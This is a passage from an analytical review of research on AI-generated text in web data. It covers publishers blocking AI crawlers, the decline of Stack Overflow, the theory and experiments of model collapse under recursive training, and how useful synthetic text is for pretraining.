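Peyronnet's prediction about who leaves first may not hold if the loss from closing grows with a publisher's traffic. Suppose closing costs c per unit of quality instead of a fixed κ. A closed publisher then earns (ω − c)θ and an open one still earns r(1 − e)θ, so θ cancels out of the comparison. Good and bad publishers would all close at the same extraction rate, and the average quality of the crawl would not change. Zhao and Berman's estimates for smaller publishers are also negative, but too imprecise to show whether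 the loss is proportional. The model therefore gives one possible reason for the pattern in news, but its central result depends on a cost that nobody has measured.

### Whether crawlers comply and what models lose

Closing a site keeps its text out of training data only if crawlers obey the owner's restrictions, and the evidence that they do is mixed. According to a summary by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, while Kim and colleagues found moderate compliance among AI bots, with some violations by programs using a false name. In June 2024 news outlets reported that the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, was ignoring robots.txt. The next month, 26 of the sites in the study went from partly allowing the crawler to banning it completely.

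Even if every AI crawler obeyed the sites that bar it, much of those sites' text would remain available for training, because older crawls still hold their pages and other sites carry copies of their articles. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested this on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages from Common Crawl, by deleting every page from sites that barred AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. The share of documents containing a long passage that matched one from the New York Times fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished its articles.

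Fan and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version of the corpus. They also trained one on a version that excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had opted out. This exclusion removed roughly another 4% of the tokens.

| Training corpus | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5% |
| Without sites that barred AI crawlers | 42.8% |
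| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

Differences this small are probably noise. On these tests, the departure of many of the most reputable sites cost the models nothing measurable.

Medicine was the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that had not opted out, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens with or without medical pages from sites that had. Including those pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on claims about science and public health. In the models trained from scratch, leaving out the closed sites also weakened knowledge of the kind found in tables and lists, and made the models easier to fool with altered facts.

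These results are reassuring about the sites that had closed by early 2025, but they aren't conclusive. Each model in the table was trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison tests the effect of changing the mix of text, not of having less of it. The models were also small, and all three scored about 32% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. A much larger model can store more rare facts, so losing the pages that contain them may harm it more.

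### Lost visits and the decision to write less

People might write less for at least three reasons, which predict different patterns. If readers cannot recognize good work, skilled writers lose the credit for it and should leave first. Only this reason is Akerlof's mechanism. If cheap generated work undercuts human work, the writers whose work is easiest to imitate should leave first, even when buyers know what they are getting. If readers ask a chatbot instead of visiting a site, activity should fall most on the subjects that chatbots handle well.

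Search traffic data mostly show that readers are getting their answers elsewhere. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, whom Peyronnet cites, estimate that AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google's search results, cut daily visits to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Bandara and colleagues collect commercial figures that show much larger declines. The top search result used to get clicks from 27% of searches and now gets them from 11% where AI answers appear, and some publishers report losing 70% to 80% of their search traffic.

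The Wikipedia estimate corresponds roughly to an e of 0.15 in Peyronnet's model, and the fall from 27% to 11% corresponds to about 0.59. Both are below 0.6, the value at which the best publishers begin to close in the worked example, though the second is only just below it. The Wikipedia figure deserves more trust because it comes from a study designed to isolate the effect of AI Overviews. The publishers who report losses of 70% or more are unlikely to be typical, but an encyclopedia may also be a poor guide to sites with recipes or product reviews.

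Zhao and Berman found that news publishers' visits, both direct and from search, fell after Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024 and changed its ranking of results that August. The new ranking may therefore have caused some of the fall. Neither explanation involves readers becoming unable to recognize good journalism.

It is less clear that fewer visits have led to less writing. Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers cut back on journalists between ChatGPT's release and May 2024. Editorial and content jobs made up a growing share of publishers' job listings. Publishers did not produce text any faster, but they put more effort into formats that a chatbot cannot easily reproduce. Interactive elements on their pages, which a text crawl mostly misses, increased by 68% relative to retail sites. The study period ended just as AI Overviews arrived, so the study cannot show how newsrooms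 responded to the larger losses of visits that followed.

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, so a fall in visits doesn't cut their income. It may still reduce the number of new volunteers, because people usually read Wikipedia before they start editing it.

### The collapse of Stack Overflow

Programmers have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that was a common source for early training corpora. According to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a Chinese report based on the site's public database, users asked 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, a fall of more than 99%.

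AI is only one cause of Stack Overflow's decline. Huxiu dates the decline to 2014, when Stack Overflow began to moderate strictly and nearly half of newcomers' questions were closed by moderators or voted down by users. To separate ChatGPT's effect from this longer decline, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by an extra 15.6% relative to these sites in about six months. Votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, so there was no sign at first that quality was falling.

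The remaining questions became harder, whereas they should have become worse if good contributors had left and bad ones had stayed. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Popular subjects, on which chatbots had the most training text, lost share to obscure ones. A study by Gallea, cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), also found that later questions were more complex and better documented.

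We would expect this if people now take their simple questions to a chatbot. Reddit, where many people go for company as much as for information, had no comparable decline over the same period. Han and colleagues also place the loss of easy questions almost entirely in popular subjects, but their evidence for this is weaker. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions sped up by 0.13 percentage points on popular subjects and by 0.11 on rare ones. The two estimates are nearly the same, but the one for rare subjects is less certain because there are so few questions to count.

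Questions on Stack Overflow have become harder on average, but there are fewer hard ones. Han and colleagues' two million questions from five years average more than 33,000 a month, and 15% of that is about 5,000, well above the 1,304 questions of every kind that the site received in July 2026. A curator therefore gets better pages on average than before, but far fewer good ones. This is a loss, but it is the opposite of a market for lemons, in which average quality falls.

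A vice president of Stack Overflow, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), replied that the site's knowledge is still there but people reach it differently. That is true of the archive of more than 24 million questions, but it has no answers about software released last month. Programmers still solve problems with new software, often in private chatbot conversations that crawlers cannot copy. The company that runs the chatbot may keep a record, so some of this knowledge could move from the public web to a few AI developers instead of disappearing.

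### Whether experts leave because nobody can tell

A study by Kenny Ching of Auckland University Business School, which followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, may be the best evidence for Akerlof's mechanism. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) describes his argument that when anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with AI, real expertise no longer stands out, and people who spent years acquiring it have less reason to share it. Ching calls this "signal compression". Recognition corresponds to price in Akerlof's model, and experts withdraw when they get only as much recognition as an average answer deserves.

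Less established contributors tended to leave first, whereas in a simple lemons model the most skilled would. After generative AI spread, high-reputation users' departures accelerated in a way that other users' did not, which gradually closed the gap.

Experts may leave Stack Overflow for reasons other than hidden quality. People who enjoy answering questions will also drift away when there are few left to answer, and experts answer the most. Quality is also unlikely to be hidden on Stack Overflow, because readers can test the code in an answer and check the contributor's reputation score. The site also banned generated answers soon after ChatGPT's release, though it enforced the ban imperfectly. A sharper test would compare subjects in which generated answers became common with subjects that lost just as many questions but kept mostly human answers. If experts left the first group faster,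 hidden quality would be the better explanation.

Evidence from outside web publishing suggests that the effect exists but may be small. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and of how entrepreneurs present themselves, found that AI improved weaker candidates' presentations slightly more than stronger candidates', which made the two groups harder to tell apart. The estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The study also shows that AI can make stronger candidates easier to pick out when it helps them more than weaker ones.

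In markets for paid creative work, competition from cheap AI output is easier to see than a problem of buyers being unable to judge quality. Huxiu reports that demand for low-value services on freelance platforms has dropped sharply. A customer who generates a product description instead of hiring someone knows what they are getting and has decided it is good enough.

The slowest effect may come from the loss of newcomers. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports on a study by Du, Li and colleagues at Beijing Normal University of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. In the communities whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half after ChatGPT's release, while committed regulars barely changed their behaviour. Most of today's experts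 began by asking basic questions. A crawl made now would still find the regulars' work, and a shortage of new experts would appear only as the regulars retire.

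## What repeated training on model output does to models

If human writers withdraw while generated text spreads, each new model will learn more from the output of earlier ones. In Akerlof's terms, generated text is a lemon only if it makes later models worse. Model collapse is the best-known reason to think it does. Researchers have proved that collapse happens under some conditions and not under others, so the risk depends on which of those conditions the web resembles.

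### The simplest case

Suppose a model is just a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean and a variance. Someone draws n numbers from the true distribution, fits a bell curve to them, and draws n new numbers from the fitted curve. They then throw away the old numbers, fit a curve to the new ones, and repeat.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance because it measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is closer to the sample than the true mean is. On average, the fitted variance is 1 − 1/n times the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. After k rounds, the expected variance is therefore

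(1 − 1/n)^k × the original variance.

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% is left after 100 rounds. With n = 10,000, 100 rounds remove only about 1% in total.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance no longer shrinks. But the model still collapses. According to a theorem in *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance goes to zero with probability 1 unless the sample size grows fast enough from round to round. The average doesn't shrink because the variance grows enormously in a few runs, which offsets its decline in nearly all the others. A developer has only one run, so the median is a better guide than the average. With n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds with the correction and about 13% without it.

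### Why rare content disappears first

Narrowing the curve affects extreme values most. If the variance falls to 37% of the original and the mean stays the same, a value that was three standard deviations from the mean is now almost five of the new, smaller standard deviations away. The frequency of values at least that extreme drops from once in 370 draws to about once in 1.4 million. The share of draws within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to 90%.

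Text works in a similar way. Suppose a model is only a table of word frequencies. A word that appears once in the original corpus will appear once on average in a generated corpus of the same size, but it has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. The frequencies of common words also fluctuate, but they are much less likely to drop to zero.

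Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that a rare word appearing c times in the original corpus survives k rounds of training with a probability of about 1 − exp(−c × g), where g falls from 1 for one round to 0.17 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred.

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Survives 1 round | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds |
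|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared at the start. Many names and facts appear only a few times in a corpus, and one that appears five times has about even odds of being gone after 13 rounds of training. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow, which is true of frequent words but not of these rare names and facts.

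Complete collapse, in which the model can produce only one word, takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues note in *Position* (2025) that the expected number of rounds of training before this happens is proportional to the size of the corpus times its entropy, a measure of variety. They reckon people could train trillions of models on a corpus as large as the public web before noticing the onset of complete collapse.

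Unlike a frequency table, a real language model can write a sentence that nobody has written before, so it may recover some of what a table would lose permanently. It can also fail to learn a fact that appears several times in its training text, and that fact then disappears sooner than it would in the table above.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish three kinds of error that build up over generations:

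- Sampling error arises because every sample is finite. It is the main cause of collapse in their account, and the only one at work in the frequency table.
- Errors of model form arise when the model cannot represent the truth. A single bell curve cannot match a distribution with two peaks, however much data there is.
- Training errors arise when the learning procedure doesn't find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data.

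They also divide collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on the articles from 115 to 34, and lower perplexity means better predictions.

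They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next generation on these continuations, which formed a new corpus of the same size. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

When Shumailov and colleagues trained later generations of models without any of the original articles, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, though that doesn't match the 34 reported for the original model. When they mixed a random 10% of the original text into every round, the models got only slightly worse.

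Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity in the paper's charts rose at first, then fell back and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The damage was therefore limited, even without any original text in the training data.

Part of the damage may also come from how Shumailov and colleagues generated the text. They used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of picking words at random according to their probabilities. That favours common wording in every round, in addition to any sampling error. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos study how the method of picking words affects collapse.

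### Replacement and accumulation

In the examples so far, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if developers add new data to the old instead. They compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from d inputs.

The original data consist of T examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². Each model then produces T new answers, with fresh noise, for the next one to learn from. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, the nth model's error on real data is

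replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

Every generation adds the same amount of error under replacement, so the total grows without limit. Under accumulation, the newest data make up only 1/n of the training set, so their noise shifts the model 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

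Accumulation also means training on more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a regime in between. Each generation discards all the old data but trains on a generated set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The error after n generations grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which increases slowly but without limit.

| Generation | Error under replacement | Error with larger generated sets | Error under accumulation |
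|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the original data therefore matters more than the amount of data, at least in this model. It matters even though nobody adds new real data after the first generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained the first generation on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained each later generation from scratch, either on the previous generation's output alone (replacement) or on the original stories plus the output of all earlier generations (accumulation). Replacement made the models worse at predicting the original stories in every architecture and size tested, while accumulation kept their predictions as good or improved them. Replacement degraded the models faster when they generated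 text by choosing likely words more often, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

Accumulation limits the damage but does not always prevent it. In a program that generates pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating generated data leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data. Developers also may not be able to afford to train on all the accumulated data. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a compromise in which each model learns from a random part of it. In experiments, the error seems to level off under this approach, but at the time nobody had proved that it must.

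### A limit on what more data can achieve

Developers want more than a bounded error because they usually rely on models improving as the corpus grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small share of generated data can eventually stop this improvement.

They also studied linear regression, but with a fixed mixture. A share p of the N training examples is generated, and the generated examples follow a slightly wrong rule. The size of the mistake is c², so c² is zero for perfect generated data. When N is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error is approximately

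σ²d/N + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at p²c² however large the corpus becomes. Dohmatob and colleagues write that collapse in this sense can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is generated.

That is correct in the limit, but 1% generated data does very little harm, because the error floor depends on the square of the share. If σ² and c² are both 1, the floor is 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only with 10,000 examples per input. If the share is 24%, as it was for pages in Common Crawl's August crawl, the floor is about 0.058, and the ordinary error reaches it at 17 examples per input. With better generated data, so that c² is 0.01, the ordinary error would not reach the floor until about 1,700 examples per input.

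This result is compatible with the one on accumulation, because an error can stay within a limit and still never reach zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether models keep getting worse, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keeps making them better.

The experiments in *Strong Model Collapse* support the theory most clearly for small networks that recognize handwritten digits, where improvement slowed and then stopped as the share of generated data rose. In language models, adding even moderate amounts of stories written by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to the training data slowed improvement. The researchers expect that improvement would eventually stop, but they did not observe this.

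Using larger models did not reliably reduce the harm from generated data. Among models trained only on generated stories, larger ones did better with fewer than about 10 billion tokens, and smaller ones did better beyond about 30 billion. In the theory, too, larger models can degrade more or less than smaller ones, depending on the amount and quality of the data.

Neither set of language-model experiments used human writing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and the model Mixtral wrote the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used as real data. The experiments show what happens when a small model's imitations dilute a much better model's text. Both kinds of text were machine-written, so the harm came from the difference in quality.

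A developer who knows which examples are generated can give them less weight. But in Dohmatob and colleagues' model, the best weight for generated examples approaches zero as the corpus grows, which amounts to discarding them.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as error on real data that rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four define it by the model's output, which loses nearly all variety, loses or blurs whole categories, loses rare content, or includes inventions unlike anything in the real data. The last, used by Dohmatob and colleagues, is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

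Researchers can therefore disagree about what the same chart shows. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Definitions can also shift within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when someone repeatedly refits a bell curve with the unbiased variance, its expected squared distance from the original grows without limit while its variance goes to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean drifts away from its true value, not because rare values are lost.

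The divergence result is less alarming than it sounds, because in any single run the mean settles down as the variance vanishes. The average distance grows without limit only because the mean drifts extremely far in a few runs. With the maximum-likelihood variance, which divides by n instead of n − 1, the mean's expected squared drift would never exceed the variance of the original data. Since the infinite divergence depends on this choice of divisor, the theorem is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to chatbots.

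Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely, because developers keep old data, add new data and filter both. They do expect models to lose some rare content and whole categories, though they can't say how much or how fast. Two of them also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are not neutral about accumulating data. But their distinction between rising error and lost content is useful for web text, because average error could keep falling while a model loses minority dialects or obscure historical figures.

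### The claim about a single data point

In May 2026 several reports suggested that the problem had an easy solution. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that adding a single human-made data point to a model's training data can prevent collapse, even if everything else is AI-generated. The reports were about a paper in *Physical Review Letters* that had appeared a year earlier as a preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). The paper studies replacement in exponential families, a class of fairly simple probability distributions. Its main examples are the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts.

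These models collapse when they are repeatedly fitted by maximum likelihood to generated data alone. Adding one outside data point in every round can prevent this, however many generated points there are. This is surprising because one outside point among a billion generated ones would barely change an ordinary estimate.

The outside point works because its effect stays in balance with the effect of chance, however many points the model generates. In a round with M generated points, chance shifts the estimate by an amount whose variance is proportional to 1/M, and the outside point pulls the estimate back towards the truth by an amount also proportional to 1/M.

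A model that avoids collapse keeps some variety but can still be too inaccurate to use. For the Poisson distribution, the formula in *Lost in Retraining* implies that m outside points per round keep the estimate about as accurate as one based on 2m real observations. With one outside point per round, a model fitted to a billion generated examples is therefore only about as accurate as one fitted to two real ones.

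King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues write, more cautiously, that the effect of outside data depends on the details of the model and on where the data come from. Building a prior assumption into the model instead worked for the Ising model but was not enough by itself for the Poisson distribution. The university reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but the team had not yet tested the idea on larger networks, and the result does not cover language models.

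### Unlabelled mixtures of human and generated text

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a setting closer to the web, where developers keep all the old data and each new batch contains both human and generated examples that nobody can tell apart. The model is again a bell curve, but it can have many dimensions.

Let h be the expected number of human examples in a round, and let N be the total number of examples collected by the end of that round. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the model's error goes to zero if and only if the sum of h/N over all rounds grows without limit.

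The condition holds if every batch is the same size and a fixed share of each is human, even if that share is only 1%. It also holds if the human share falls towards zero slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of the round. If the share falls in proportion to 1/√t, the condition fails and the error levels off above zero.

A steady supply of human text is not always enough to eliminate the error. Suppose people write the same amount in every round, while the amount of generated text added per round rises by a fixed quantity. The pool then grows roughly with the square of t, and the sum of h/N stays finite, so under Turgeman and Tirer's condition the error never disappears. Dilution alone can therefore do lasting damage, even if no human writers leave.

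Even if the error goes to zero, it may do so very slowly. When the generated share α of each new batch is less than half, the mean squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to 1/N, as it would with purely human data. When α is more than half, the error falls only in proportion to 1/N^(2(1 − α)).

| Generated share of new data | How many times more data it takes to halve the error |
|---|---|
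| Less than 50% | 2 |
| 60% | 2.4 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 32 |
| 99% | about 10^15 |

The table shows the generated share of new data, so it should be compared with the half of new English articles that Graphite classed as generated, not with the 24% of all crawled pages. By that measure, the web is close to the point where generated text starts to slow learning. The effect is mild at first but severe by the time 90% of new data is generated.

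This also shows when a detector is worth using. When the generated share is below 50%, even a perfect detector brings only a limited gain. Above 50%, the gain increases as the pool grows. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations, with a million examples of which 90% to 95% are generated, removing the generated ones helps about as much as having a thousand times more real data. Even a detector that catches 90% of generated examples and wrongly drops 1% of human ones would reduce a generated share of 90% to 48%, just below the threshold.

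Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. As their theory predicts, quality improved more slowly when more of the pictures were generated. But when the generated share was large, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect that their simple training method and small model caused this. The stall could also be the kind of plateau that Dohmatob and colleagues describe.

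### Errors that do not average out

These two theories differ mainly in what they assume about a model's mistakes. Turgeman and Tirer assume the mistakes are random. Each model reproduces what it has learned without systematic bias, so fresh human data gradually correct it. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the generated data have a fixed fault that more data cannot remove.

Generated web text seems to have some faults that don't average out, however much of it is collected. For example, Dolezal and colleagues found it much more positive in tone than human text.

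A small addition to Turgeman and Tirer's model shows how such a slant could build up. Suppose that every model's output differs from what it learned by a fixed amount b, and that a constant share α of new data is generated. The pool then settles where the human data pull it back as strongly as the generated data push it away, at a distance from the truth of

α/(1 − α) × b.

If 24% of new data are generated, the distance is about a third of b. At 50% it equals b, and at 90% it is nine times b. So even with a systematic slant, the models' drift is limited as long as people keep contributing a fixed share of the data. But the error is permanent, and it grows quickly as the generated share rises above half.

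### Several models learning from one another

Most theories of collapse consider a single model trained on its own output. On the web, a company's model also learns from its competitors' output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) treats this as an unintentional interaction caused by developers using shared data.

A mixture of models is safer if the models make different mistakes. Suppose ten models contribute equally to the generated text, and each has a slant of the same size but in a random direction. The slants partly cancel out, leaving an average slant about a third of the original size. If all ten have the same slant, perhaps because their developers used the same crawl and trained them to please similar customers, mixing them doesn't reduce it.

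*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) studies this experimentally, starting from the OPT-125m set-up of Shumailov and colleagues. As its title indicates, diversity among the models reduced knowledge collapse. That is encouraging, but such experiments cannot show whether today's commercial chatbots differ enough from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies the question mathematically, treating the models as a network and following errors along the chains through which one model learns from another.

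### Which regime the web resembles

The web is much closer to accumulation than to replacement, because old crawls remain available. People also continue to add new writing, which makes the web better in one respect than the accumulation that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied. Training on ordinary web crawls is therefore unlikely to cause the dramatic forms of collapse, in which models end up producing gibberish.

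Whether generated text still does lasting harm depends largely on how fast it grows compared with human writing. If the generated share of new articles stays near 50%, Turgeman and Tirer's condition is easily met. If it rises towards 90%, models could still improve, but each improvement would require far more data or a good detector. These calculations also assume that models train on whatever the web contains. In practice, people choose which generated text to publish and curators filter it, so the generated text in a corpus may be better than a model's raw output.

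The answer also differs between subjects, because the protection comes from human text that existed before the generated text arrived. Turgeman and Tirer show that even if nobody adds another human example, the mean squared error of the estimated mean at most doubles. That error starts very low for a subject like medieval architecture, on which people had already written a great deal. Doubling it matters much more for a programming tool released this month, which may have only a few pages of human writing to start from.

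All of these theories also assume that the truth stays the same. When a tax rule or a piece of software changes, training on old human-written pages no longer corrects a model's mistakes about it and may add to them.

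## Whether generated text is worth less for training, and what quality filters keep

Model collapse is damage that builds up over several generations of models. Generated text could also be a lemon within a single round of training, if a page of it improved a model less than the human-written page it replaced. Researchers have mostly tested this with synthetic data, and their results depend on what the generated text contains and how much human text accompanies it.

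### Synthetic text mixed with raw web text

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The web text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like prose; web pages rewritten as questions and answers; and textbook chapters written from outlines based on the crawl. They then measured each trained model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, on varied English texts not used in its training.

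Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on raw web text, and those trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse. But models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when there was plenty of text to train on.

In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-like rewrites was about 30%. The best share of textbook chapters was often below 5% in the smaller experiments and rose in the larger ones. Models trained on a mix with one third textbook chapters overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on two thirds textbook chapters did worse than those trained with none.

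A generated page's value to a curator depends on what else is in the corpus, whereas a lemon in Akerlof's model is worth the same to a buyer however many others are for sale. The same generated textbook chapter can therefore be valuable in one training mixture and worth little in another.

Kang and colleagues also estimated how good each mixture could become. They fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

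where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Raw web text alone had the highest E. If generated text were only a slightly wrong copy of human text, as in the model of Dohmatob and colleagues, adding it should have raised E instead. However, these estimates extrapolate far beyond the models that Kang and colleagues trained, and they cover just one round of training.

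The comparison is also biased in favor of synthetic text, because the baseline was an unfiltered crawl. When a model rewrites a messy page in clear prose, it removes some of the bad writing that a filter would have removed.

### Synthetic text mixed with filtered web text

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared synthetic text with well-filtered web text. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. The web text came from DCLM and FineWeb, two filtered versions of Common Crawl. They split FineWeb into high-grade and low-grade pages by an automatic score for educational quality. They also tested Cosmopedia, a corpus that the model Mixtral generated.

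| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-grade web pages | 8.8 |
| Cosmopedia | 10.3 |
| High-grade web pages | 11.8 |
| DCLM | 13.8 |
| High-grade pages rewritten as tutorials, without originals | 12.3 |
| Half low-grade originals, half low-grade pages rewritten as tutorials | 9.6 |
| Half high-grade originals, half low-grade pages rewritten as tutorials | 13.0 |
| Half high-grade originals, half high-grade pages rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |

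Replacing half of the high-grade human pages with machine-rewritten low-grade pages raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0, so in that mixture the rewritten pages were more useful for training than the human pages they replaced. When the rewritten pages were mixed with low-grade originals instead, the score rose only from 8.8 to 9.6.

The format of the rewritten text mattered most. Rewriting high-grade pages as maths problems and mixing them with originals gave a score of 15.3, and rewriting them as tables gave 14.8. Wikipedia-style paraphrases gave 13.1, less than DCLM with no synthetic text. Leaving out the original pages lowered the score for all four new formats that Niklaus and colleagues designed, by 0.1 points for maths problems and by 2.0 for tutorials.

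Every mixture tested, from 10% to 90% synthetic, beat DCLM, and the best were 60% to 80% synthetic. That is at least twice the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend. The choice of test probably explains much of the difference, because a page rewritten as a maths problem or a list of questions and answers somewhat resembles a benchmark. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, so their figure is probably the better guide for a general-purpose corpus.

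Niklaus and colleagues compared maths problems generated by two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, and found that SmolLM2's less tidy text trained better models. All of the 1,000 Qwen outputs they examined had a distinct problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But Qwen's outputs were more alike. In a larger sample of 10,000 from each model, 7,619 of Qwen's opened with the same word, whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call this sameness template collapse and blame it for the weaker results from Qwen's text. Their explanation is plausible but not certain, because SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, and the correlation between rigid formatting and lower scores was weak (−0.29).

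In most of these experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters produced text about as useful for training as one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found that text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better than text from one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse. More capable chatbots will therefore not necessarily make the web's generated text better for training.

### Why a rewritten page differs from filler

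A developer who rewrites a page has chosen it, and the page supplies the facts. In filler, the model usually supplies the content as well as the wording, and the publisher keeps whatever attracts visitors. Kang and colleagues' textbook chapters resemble filler more than the rewritten pages do, because the model supplied most of their content. The chapters were also the least useful of the three kinds of text. But even they had an educational purpose, which filler usually lacks.

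Developers also check synthetic text before using it, though often only lightly. Kang and colleagues applied a few simple rules. SmolLM2's text was useful even though nearly a third of the sampled maths problems lacked a full solution. The choice of source pages and the human text in the mixture seem to matter more than the checking.

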